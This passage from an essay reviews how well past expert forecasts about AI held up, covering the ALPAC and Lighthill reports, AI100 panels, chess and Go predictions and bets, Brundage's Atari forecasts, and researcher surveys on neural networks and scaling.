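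ALPAC led to the end of American funding, but this probably explains little of why its forecast came true. Researchers in Canada, France, Japan and the Soviet Union kept working, and none of them produced good translations of unrestricted text either. They lacked large amounts of translated text in digital form and computers able to learn from it, and a bigger American budget for writing grammar rules would not have supplied either.

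The committee was also right about machine aids. Software that stores a translator's earlier work and looks up terms became standard in the 1990s.

The committee's worst misjudgement was about demand. It asked what government agencies and scientists needed in 1966 and found that there were enough translators to meet that need. Most of what machines translate today, such as web pages, menus and private messages, would otherwise go untranslated. Comparing machine translation with the price of a human translator made sense for a Soviet physics paper, but it is irrelevant for this material. As machine translation improved, the time r that a human version saved each reader also shrank towards zero, so the break-even number of readers grew far beyond twenty.

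ALPAC forecast the near future of machine translation well, using good measurements of its state at the time. The committee could not have learned from those measurements which method would eventually work.

### Lighthill's report of 1973

The next influential verdict covered AI as a whole and had a single author, James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who didn't work in AI. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned his report. He wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". His most notorious example was machine translation, for which he cited ALPAC. Treating the two reports as separate expert verdicts against AI therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

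Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion, in which a program that searches through possible sequences of steps soon has too many to examine. With thirty choices at each step, there are 810,000 sequences of four steps and about 656 billion of eight. He thought programs avoided this only when people supplied knowledge of the particular problem. He therefore expected practical automation and computer models of the brain to progress over the next twenty-five years, each closely tied to its own subject, while the general research meant to connect them, including robotics, faded away.

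Up to 1998, Lighthill's forecast was fair in one respect. The commercial successes of the 1980s were expert systems filled with specialists' rules, and Deep Blue used chips and evaluation rules made for chess. But general AI research did not fade away. The forecast looks poor after 2012, because variants of one general method, the trained neural network, took over image recognition, speech, translation and Go. Lighthill correctly described the limits of the programs he saw but assumed that later programs would share them.

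The council printed replies alongside the report, which committees rarely do. One was from Michie, who disagreed sharply, so readers in 1973 could see that there was no consensus.

### From the AAAI panel to AI100

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its 2009 interim report recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves faster and faster. The panel was also sceptical about large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems, but recommended more research on how to verify their behaviour.

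The panel gave no dates or probabilities for any of this. Its scepticism about an intelligence explosion hasn't been proved wrong, but few people on any side expected an explosion within seventeen years. The recommendation has held up better than the scepticism about control, which a later panel in the same line largely abandoned.

That later panel belongs to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). It grew out of the 2008–09 discussions, which raised questions that Horvitz found too large for a single study. Stanford University accepted his proposal for AI100 in 2014. Every five years a standing committee recruits a new panel to answer the same broad questions, so AI100 ought to be an ideal record of expert opinion.

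The 2016 panel forecast life in a North American city in 2030. It wrote that self-driving transport "will soon be commonplace". Ten years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but nearly everyone else still drives or has a human driver, so the forecast was too early. The panel did better on language. Six years before ChatGPT, it expected research to move towards systems that could hold a conversation, and it expected more real-time translation between people soon. It also found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", which was correct if "imminent" is taken literally to mean within a few years.

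The 2021 panel, led by the computer scientist Michael Littman, is harder to score because its main points were descriptions of 2021 and recommendations, which leave little to check. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021) gives the main takeaway as the mixed reception of AI in society. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study* stresses the need to pay attention to everyday uses and abuses of the technology. The panel came closest to a forecast when it warned that AI-made disinformation, including faked video, had "the potential to become a threat to democracy". That warning was right in direction, since the next panel found that people could no longer assume photographs and recordings to be trustworthy, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

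The 2021 panel's omissions matter more. It finished its work a year after GPT-3 and a year before ChatGPT. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the 2026 panel, said that general-purpose AI tools had since gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality", as Constantin reports in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). His panel said that AI was now transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed to be beyond its reach. It also concluded that few people had predicted the present state of AI even five years earlier, implicitly counting the earlier panels among those who had not.

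The twelve members of the 2026 panel wrote that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". They expect training on ever more data and computing power to run into limits, and the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It is too early to score this forecast, and scoring it will never be easy, because letting a model reason for longer also takes more computing power. Almost any future success could therefore count as a continuation of the old approach or a departure from it.

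The panel's members also wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." That expectation has already come true, since they published on 10 November 2026, ten days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why committees write what nobody objects to

Committees of this kind usually divide the draft among their members, circulate it and revise it until everyone will sign. A sentence stays in if no member objects strongly enough to hold up the report. If each of twelve members independently has a 90% chance of accepting a bold forecast, the chance that all twelve accept it is 0.9¹², or 28%. For a bland sentence that each has a 99% chance of accepting, it is 89%. Real members talk to each other and give way, so the exact figures mean little, but the process still favors bland sentences over bold ones.

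Dates and numbers are the easiest things to object to. If one committee member expects an event in 2030 and another in 2070, both can sign a report that says "in the coming decades" without changing their minds, and the reader can't tell that their estimates are forty years apart. The signatures show only that nobody refused the wording, not how confident anyone was.

Lighthill wrote alone and didn't need a committee's agreement, which partly explains why he was so much blunter than the AI100 panels. ALPAC was also blunt, despite having seven members. Some of them had made up their minds beforehand, and its sponsors needed a clear answer to decide whether to keep funding a specific kind of research. The AI100 panels answer broad questions for a general audience, and no budget depends on whether they predict a specific year.

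A committee could show disagreement by publishing each member's probability estimates, or by polling other researchers, as the AAAI did for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. ALPAC published no such figures, so although its forecast can be judged correct, readers can't tell whether its seven members gave useful machine translation by 1976 a 20% chance or no chance.

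## Public predictions, bets and match odds on chess and Go

A chess match ends with a score, so anyone can check a forecast that a computer will win one by a certain year. People publicly predicted when computers would win at chess and Go, and sometimes bet on it.

### Simon's ten years and Levy's bet

Herbert Simon made the first famous dated prediction about computer chess on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). This was the first of several ten-year predictions in the speech, which he had prepared with Allen Newell and which was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon based the chess prediction on what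 computers could already do. One played checkers fairly well, and several others had "the rudiments of chess".

The mathematician Richard Bellman immediately objected to the forecast in a *Letter to the Editor*. He offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. According to Simon and Newell's published reply (1958), he thought their forecasts were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

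Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, almost forty years after Simon's speech and nearly thirty after the deadline. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. This is generous, because although he was right that a computer would beat the world champion, which many people denied for decades afterwards, it took four times as long as he had said.

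Muehlhauser suggests that some of the early optimism may have come from the idea that solving chess would be roughly equivalent to solving AI in general. The blog New Savanna (2022) quotes him and objects that chess is a very specialised domain and not at all characteristic of human thought. Deep Blue supports this objection, since it could only play chess.

In the summer of 1968, John McCarthy lost a game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy told Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year, offered to bet £500 that none would. McCarthy and the party's host, Donald Michie, each took half the bet. Levy tells the story in Newborn's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Seymour Papert of MIT wanted to bet on five years, but Levy thought that unfair to Papert and accepted a £250 bet from him on the original terms.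 Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, added another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his stake, bringing the total to £1,250.

Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, by 3½ to 1½. He nearly lost the first game, and he lost the fourth after deliberately trying the sharp tactical play that suited the machine. He judged the program at least 200 rating points weaker than himself. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 76%.

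Levy won a second bet, for $1,000, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*, he played Deep Thought, a program built by four graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, in London on 12 and 13 December 1989. He lost 4–0, as he had predicted, so McCarthy and his partners had been eleven years too early. Levy had retired from competitive chess in 1978, but he thought Deep Thought was stronger than he had been at his best.

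McCarthy paid the bet in 1978 and sent a friendly letter with the money. He had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, and he was sorry that the real progress had come from "brute force" programs, which examine huge numbers of positions fairly unintelligently.

Levy won his bets, but his longer forecasts were too cautious. According to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course*, he doubted in 1973 that any program would become an International Master before 2000, and said that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Programs reached International Master strength in the late 1980s. His ten-year bet tested only his forecast for 1978, so he could win it and still be wrong about later years.

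### Chess specialists in the 1980s

By the 1980s, the people building chess programs disagreed widely about when a computer would beat the world champion. After the last round of a 1982 tournament for programs, Monroe Newborn, who had written one of the entrants, predicted it would happen in five years. Ken Thompson, who had built a stronger program, said it would take more than twenty. The most common answer was by the year 2000 or shortly afterwards. In 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

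At the 1989 world computer chess championship in Edmonton, Levy and Newborn asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a computer would defeat the world champion. An online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), reports the answers from their book. The mean answer was 2005, excluding anyone who answered "never", and the median was about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Thought team said 1994, and Levy said 2014.

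Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 2000. By 1993 he had moved his forecast to 2010–2020, because he had spent a couple of years trying to get his program to judge a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way and no friendly pawns beside it. Such a pawn wins some games and is lost in others. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program couldn't, and he doubted that it could ever search far enough ahead to find out. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so the revision increased Hyatt's error from three years to at least thirteen.

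| Forecast | Made in | Year forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | 30 years too early |
| McCarthy and Michie, on beating Levy | 1968 | by 1978 | 11 years too early |
| Newborn | 1982 | by 1987 | 10 years too early |
| Levy's graph of ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Edmonton poll, median | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years too late |
| Edmonton poll, mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years too late |
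| Levy's own opinion | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years too late |
| Deep Thought's builders | 1990 | "perhaps as soon as 1992" | 5 years too early |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

The errors are calculated as if the question was about winning one match. Deep Blue won by only 3½ to 2½, and IBM never let it play again. World champions drew matches against commercial programs in 2002 and 2003 and lost one in 2006. If the question was about lasting superiority, the date might be nearer to 2005, which would make the mean of the Edmonton poll look very accurate.

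The best human players were worse at predicting computers' progress than the programmers. Kasparov said "No way" when asked in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later, the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

### Did extrapolated ratings do better?

Levy's 1986 graph, based on the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985, gave a date of 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The median prediction of the specialists asked in Edmonton was 2000, three years too late. Individual opinions were less dependable. Hsu's prediction of 1994 and Hyatt's original prediction of 2000 were each three years off, and Larry Kaufmann, also asked in Edmonton, missed by only two years with 1995. But in 1989 Levy predicted 2014, which was seventeen years too late.

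Deep Thought's builders predicted their next machine's rating from its planned speed. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) wrote that each extra ply of search (one more move by one side) had added about 200 rating points. With good pruning of bad lines, each ply meant examining about six times as many positions. They planned a machine at least 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought. Since log 1,000 / log 6 is about 3.9, that speed would add almost four plies, or nearly 800 points, and take the machine to about 3,400. Kasparov's best rating was some 500 points lower. Kasparov replied that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

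The schedule was the larger error. Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997, and it examined about 200 million positions a second, not the planned billion. The 200-point rule also looks too generous at this level. At Deep Blue's speed, it implies a rating of about 3,200 and an expected score of more than five points out of six against Kasparov. Six games are too few to be conclusive, but Levy (1997) also concluded that Deep Blue was only one of the world's top four players, along with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

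Extending the trend in chess ratings in a straight line, a cruder method, would have given a better date. By Hsu and colleagues' account, the best program passed 2,000 in 1979 and Deep Thought stood at 2,552 in the summer of 1990, a gain of 50 points a year. At that rate, a program would match Kasparov's record of about 2,900 on the same scale in seven more years, in 1997. Anyone doing this calculation today knows the right answer and could choose points to fit it, but starting from 1966, when a program first played like an average tournament player (about 1,500), gives nearly the same date, 1998.

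Simon could use none of this in 1957, when no program had a rating. According to Hsu and colleagues, programmers could not make a machine follow all the rules of chess until 1958.

### Go before AlphaGo

After 1997, researchers looking for a harder game than chess turned to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory on a 19-by-19 board. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the New York Times in 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the game.

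In *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), three specialists who had worked on game-playing programs explained why the methods used for chess did not work for Go. A chess player has about 40 possible moves at each turn, while a Go player can have more than 250. Evaluating positions was a bigger obstacle, because a chess program can add up the value of the pieces, but the worth of a Go stone depends on all the other stones and on which of them will survive.

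From about 2005, programmers avoided evaluation altogether by using Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this thousands of times. If random play wins 73% of the time after move A and 54% after move B, A is probably better. The program then runs more simulations of the moves that look promising.

Go programs improved quickly at first. By 2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap, which Schaeffer and colleagues took as the level of a very strong amateur. They noted that progress had slowed and expected programs to match the best humans "eventually", without giving a year. When Wired pressed Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, for a date that same year, he reluctantly suggested about ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later, about eight years earlier than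 Coulom had suggested.

A better-known but less careful poll took place in June 2012, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. According to ACM (2012), more than 30 winners of its Turing Award took part, before an audience of over 1,000. A moderator asked for a show of hands on when computers would win at Go, starting at 90 years and going down ten years at a time. Only one person chose less than ten years. A LessWrong post, *June 2012: 0/33 Turing Award winners predict computers*, presents this as a collective failure of world-leading experts.

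The poll was poor, as commenters on the post point out. Some people seem to have taken "10 years" to mean "about ten years" and others "within ten years", and many never raised a hand. Few of the prize-winners worked on games. Thompson had also just told the audience that everyone but him had been too optimistic about chess at a championship around 1980. According to the post, his own prediction for chess was 2011, which was fourteen years too late. The crowd at the 1982 tournament had come much closer.

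For Go, another commenter estimates that programs had been gaining about one stone of handicap a year for decades. In 2012 the program Zen was less than five stones behind the best humans, so the trend pointed to about 2017, one year after the event. The commenter wrote after the result was known and allows for an error of one or two stones. An observer in 2014 who extrapolated from only the previous two years could have predicted a date far in the future, because Zen had beaten a leading professional with a four-stone handicap in March 2012 and the best published result two years later was still four stones.

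### Policy and value networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The company kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced it in *AlphaGo*. According to Google's announcement, computers before AlphaGo had played Go only as well as amateurs.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. The policy network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier method, and then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network looks at a position and estimates who will win. In the search, AlphaGo explores the move a in position s that has the highest value of

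Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result so far of simulations that began with that move, and P(s,a) is the probability the policy network gives it. N(s) counts the simulations that have passed through the position, N(s,a) counts those that tried the move, and c is a constant. The program tries moves with a high P(s,a) early. As it tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and Q(s,a) matters more. At the position where the search stops, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the outcome of one quick simulated game.

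The policy network narrows the search tree. Looking four moves ahead with 250 choices at each turn means nearly four billion sequences, but only 10,000 if the program considers just ten moves at each turn. The value network supplies the evaluation that Schaeffer and colleagues had found so hard to program and had decided to do without.

The playing record up to 2014 did not reflect this gain because no leading program used such networks. The first public signs came in December 2014, when researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere reported neural networks that chose good moves without search. To predict the gain, a forecaster would have had to notice these papers, judge that the networks would combine well with search, and guess that a company with hundreds of processors was working on the combination.

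### The odds against Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol agreed to play AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016 and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo won 4–1.

His confidence was reasonable on the evidence he had. DeepMind rated the October version at about 3,140, and Lee was at roughly 3,500 on the same scale. A gap of 360 points gives the weaker player an 11% chance in each game and, if the games are independent, about a 1% chance of winning three or more out of five. But AlphaGo had another five months to train, and DeepMind later rated the version that Lee faced about 600 points higher. Nobody outside the company could see that improvement, so odds based on the October games reflected an older, weaker version of AlphaGo.

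The January announcement had shifted opinion. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* treated the outcome of the coming match as uncertain and named many-player poker as the game computers would struggle to win "for a while". A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

### Brundage's Atari forecasts

Few researchers have published AI forecasts with probabilities and later scored them. Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, did both, most fully in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He mainly forecast how well AI programs would play a set of about 50 old Atari video games, which the 2016 survey of AI researchers also used for milestones. The usual measure scores a program on each game, with 0% for random play and 100% for matching a professional tester, and takes the median across all the games.

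In spring 2016 Brundage drew a straight line and an exponential curve through the past scores and expected a median of 190–250% by the end of the year, which turned out about right. He repeated the exercise in January 2017, this time with probabilities. He gave an 80% chance to a median of 300–500% by the end of the year, 60% to the narrower range of 400–500%, and 60% to a mean of 1,500–4,000%. DeepMind's new Ape-X system reached a median of 434%, and he counted all three forecasts as correct.

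Brundage reports a Brier score of 0.22 over twelve forecasts, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The calculation includes one conditional forecast that he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21. The three forecasts based on Atari trends average 0.12. The other eight, on subjects such as speech recognition and the game StarCraft, average just under 0.25. He had based some of them on the opinions of a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a research area was. All his misses overestimated progress, though several of the questions had no upper limit, so his forecasts on those could not have underestimated it.

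The trend's success depends on counting Ape-X, which used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best system Brundage found with resources comparable to those of 2016 reached only 223%, and Marc Bellemare, an expert who helped him resolve the questions, thought none of the three forecasts would have come true with equal computing power. If all three had failed, their average score would be 0.45 instead of 0.12. The forecasts also rest on much the same data, so they are closer to one test than to three.

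Brundage also put a 90% probability on no human beating a version of AlphaGo like the one in Seoul over five games. In February 2016, before the Seoul match, most professionals would have called that forecast absurd. In May 2017 Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, lost to AlphaGo 3–0.

### Why chess came late and Go came early

The contrast is partly explained by how long before the event each prediction was made. Simon spoke forty years before the event he predicted, so he could easily guess too early. Coulom spoke less than two years before his, so he could hardly have missed by much unless he guessed too late. The same applies to the chess specialists, whose guesses were generally too early in the 1950s and 1960s and fell on both sides of the right date in the 1980s. But Hut spoke in 1997, nineteen years before the event, and still guessed about eighty years too late, so timing isn't the full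 explanation.

The early chess forecasters had seen easy first steps but had no measurements, much like Léon Dostert with his six rules of Russian grammar. They also expected to succeed by imitating human thought, which was much harder than they supposed. Computers won once they were fast enough for a method that many of the forecasters disliked.

The Go specialists knew their field far better and were right that its programs would stall at the level of strong amateurs. But they assumed that the next ten years would bring refinements of Monte Carlo search, and a method from another part of AI overtook them. Hyatt had made a similar mistake about chess when he judged the future by a problem his own program couldn't solve. Embarrassment over Simon's forecast probably also encouraged late predictions, since by 2012 a computer scientist was much more likely to be laughed at for naming an early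 date than a late one.

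## Polls about which methods would work: neural networks and language models

The Go specialists got the date wrong because they misjudged which method would work. AI researchers have argued since the 1950s about which methods are worth their time, and these opinions affect hiring and funding more directly than guesses about 2050 do.

Expert opinions about which methods will work seldom include a date or an agreed test, but two can be compared with later events: the low regard for neural networks before 2012 and the doubt that larger language models would lead to human-level AI.

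### Neural networks before 2012

No known poll from before 2012 asked a broad group of AI researchers whether neural networks would succeed, so the evidence is indirect. The most frequently quoted evidence is a recollection by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes their statement that convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, were "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer vision and machine-learning communities" until 2012. All three had defended neural networks for years before the field accepted them, so they are not neutral witnesses.

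*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) tells a similar story, in which the "symbolic" school of AI, whose programs apply explicit rules to symbols, "mocked and ostracized" researchers who used neural networks. But the paper's comparison of how often scientists cited each kind of work doesn't fit that story well. Symbolic work pulled ahead in the early 1960s, but neural network papers clearly led again from the mid-1990s, more than fifteen years before AlexNet.

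The citation counts don't settle the matter either. The search covered every field of science, so a paper that used a small neural network to predict river levels would count as much as one on computer vision. The search also left out support vector machines, a statistical method for drawing a boundary between classes of examples. By 2010 these were the main rivals of neural networks in image recognition. Neural networks could easily have been ahead of expert systems in the citation counts while being out of favour in computer vision laboratories.

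In early 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from a leading computer vision conference and told the organisers that the reviews were too poor to answer. The paper described a convolutional network that labelled every part of a scene, and a machine learning conference accepted it later that year. His letter, written at the time, is better evidence than later recollections, but reviewers reject good papers every year, so one case can't establish that they were prejudiced against neural networks.

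The evidence on funding is thinner. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small research programme on neural computation, led by Hinton, which participants have often credited with sustaining work on the subject. A proper test would compare total grants for neural networks with those for rival methods.

The best documented sign of which methods researchers expected to work is the list of entries to the ImageNet contest, in which every team trained a program on the same 1.2 million photographs. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and only one team did in 2012. An entry takes months of work, so a team's choice of method is some evidence of what it expects to win, but the choice also depends on what the team can build. Training a large network on so many photographs required graphics processors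 and unusual programming skill, so some teams may have avoided networks without thinking them hopeless.

Neural networks had already done well in other contests. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Jürgen Schmidhuber counts eight international pattern recognition contests that his team won between 2009 and 2012. He reports that the team's network did twice as well as people in a 2011 contest on recognising traffic signs, and six times as well as the best method without a neural network. Schmidhuber has long argued that others get too much credit for deep learning, but the contests were public, so anyone in computer vision could have looked up the results. Speech researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM were also getting better results with deep networks before October 2012. "Forsaken" therefore describes mainstream computer vision fairly well,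 but the rest of AI less well.

### The ImageNet result

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so each program could give five answers per photograph and was counted right if one matched the label. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports that the early winning programs computed features that researchers had designed by hand, such as the directions of edges in each patch of the image, and passed these to a support vector machine. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

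In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million adjustable numbers. It learned its own features from the raw colour values of the photographs. Its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's.

The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of about 26%, no better than the previous year's winner, so the older approach had not improved that year. If its error had kept falling by 2.4 points a year, as it did from 2010 to 2011, it would have reached AlexNet's result in about 2015.

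In an anonymous interview with Cardon and colleagues in March 2018, a computer vision researcher recalled the announcement, made at a conference in October 2012. In this account, the leading figures of the field protested that the method couldn't work, and saw ten years of careful refinement thrown out. The witness gave an error rate of 17%, which is nearly right, and a network size of 100 million parameters, which is much too high. The witness belonged to a group of French researchers who had taken part in the revival of neural networks. The shock was probably real, but the remembered dialogue is less reliable than the contest's published scores.

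One remembered exchange does match the documents. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, asked LeCun whether the new network differed fundamentally from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he said it didn't. The organisers' history lists two technical novelties, an efficient program for graphics processors and "dropout", which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. So the doubters had underrated an old method that nobody had yet run at this size on this many photographs.

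Computer vision researchers changed their minds quickly. The organisers of the ImageNet challenge record that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks, as did almost all teams in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a winning error rate of 6.7% for 2014 and 3.57% for 2015, the first year the winner beat a trained person's rate of roughly 5%. The organisers retired the task in 2017, when the error rate was 2.25%.

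Experts in image recognition corrected a mistaken opinion about methods within about two years because they all accepted the same test, but researchers who disagree about the route to human-level AI have no such test.

### The survey of Müller and Bostrom

A month after the ImageNet announcement, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom began sending AI researchers a short questionnaire. Their paper *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the answers from four groups.

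| Group | Asked | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 10% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% |

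The first of the four main questions asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI. The other three were about when HLMI would arrive and what would follow. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, a less demanding definition than the large surveys since 2016 have used. Respondents could choose as many of the seventeen approaches as they liked, and the table shows ten of them.

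| Option | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (programs that combine modules for memory, planning and so on) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists discover in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
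| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

AlexNet combined the options in fourth, fifth and sixth place. The published percentages don't show what share of people ticked all three, but it can't have been more than 35.5%. If the choices were independent, it would have been about 5% (0.396 × 0.373 × 0.355). People who ticked one of the three were probably more likely to tick the others, so the real share is likely between these figures.

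The three most popular options all draw on the study of the human mind or brain. When Herbert Simon made his chess prediction in 1957, he also expected to succeed by imitating human thought. The same assumption shaped a question at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where participants voted on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought by machine. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results, in which 29% of the 89 voters chose a hundred years or more and 21% chose never. Without first gaining that understanding, engineers have since built programs that converse, translate and prove theorems.

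But this survey is poor evidence of a mistaken consensus, because no option received a majority. Four in ten respondents chose neural networks, so the approach was not a fringe choice. The ImageNet result may already have changed some minds before the survey, or accounts of researchers rejecting neural networks may be exaggerated, but we can't tell which without an earlier poll.

The sample is also odd. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and most of the philosophy group did no technical work. Only 29 replies came from the most cited authors. The groups differed significantly on only one option, copying a whole brain in software. In the general intelligence group 46% chose it, while none of the most cited authors did. Hubert Dreyfus, whose criticism of AI in the 1960s had held up well, refused to answer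 what he called a "biased questionnaire".

Respondents may not have thought hard about the options. About thirty ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Most of the others either skipped the question about dates or contradicted themselves. Müller and Bostrom give the options little weight, describing the list as "an eclectic mix". They put the question first partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before naming a year.

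### Scaling language models: the survey of 2022

Ten years later, most researchers working on language used neural networks, and the debate had shifted to their size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that a much larger network trained on much more text could do things its predecessors couldn't. Some researchers concluded that scaling, or adding more computing power and data, would solve the remaining problems.

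*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) put this view to researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the published results cover only the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. They were about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that condition.

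The statement about scaling made a strong claim, that with any computing power and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option, and only 17% agreed or weakly agreed.

With 327 answers, chance could shift that figure by about four percentage points either way. Self-selection is a bigger worry. About 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter, 73% worked in academia, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association.

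Respondents could reject the statement because they thought scaling would leave a single problem in the field unsolved, so the 83% who disagreed did not necessarily expect progress from scaling to stall. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. Some of those who rejected the statement must therefore have thought that scaling would achieve a great deal but not everything.

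Half of the researchers surveyed (50%) thought that explicit representations of language structure, based on linguistic theory, would be necessary for some important problems. About as many (51%) said the same of strong assumptions that experts build into a system by hand. Progress so far has counted against both views. The leading systems for translation, question answering and programming learned from text without anyone giving them a grammar. The claim about linguistic structure hasn't been refuted, because some unsolved problem could still require it, but the range of unsolved problems has shrunk since 2022.

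In the survey, 61% of respondents thought it likely that at least one of the five most cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results of the last fifty years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought the most cited systems of 2022 drew little from cognitive science beyond rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens, all more than fifty years old.

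### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

The survey also asked people to guess what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement, choosing from bands twenty percentage points wide. Michael et al. averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
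| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

The thirty-point gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. Researchers thought their field was split almost evenly, but about five in six of those who took a side rejected the statement.

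Part of this gap may come from ignorance rather than a mistaken belief. Michael and colleagues mention that people who don't know what others in their field think may guess near the middle. The table fits this explanation quite well, since the average guess on each of the four lopsided statements falls between the true figure and 50%. The survey shows that researchers underestimated how lopsided opinion in their field was. It doesn't prove that they were especially mistaken about their peers' views on scaling, because the gap on neighbouring sciences is nearly as large.

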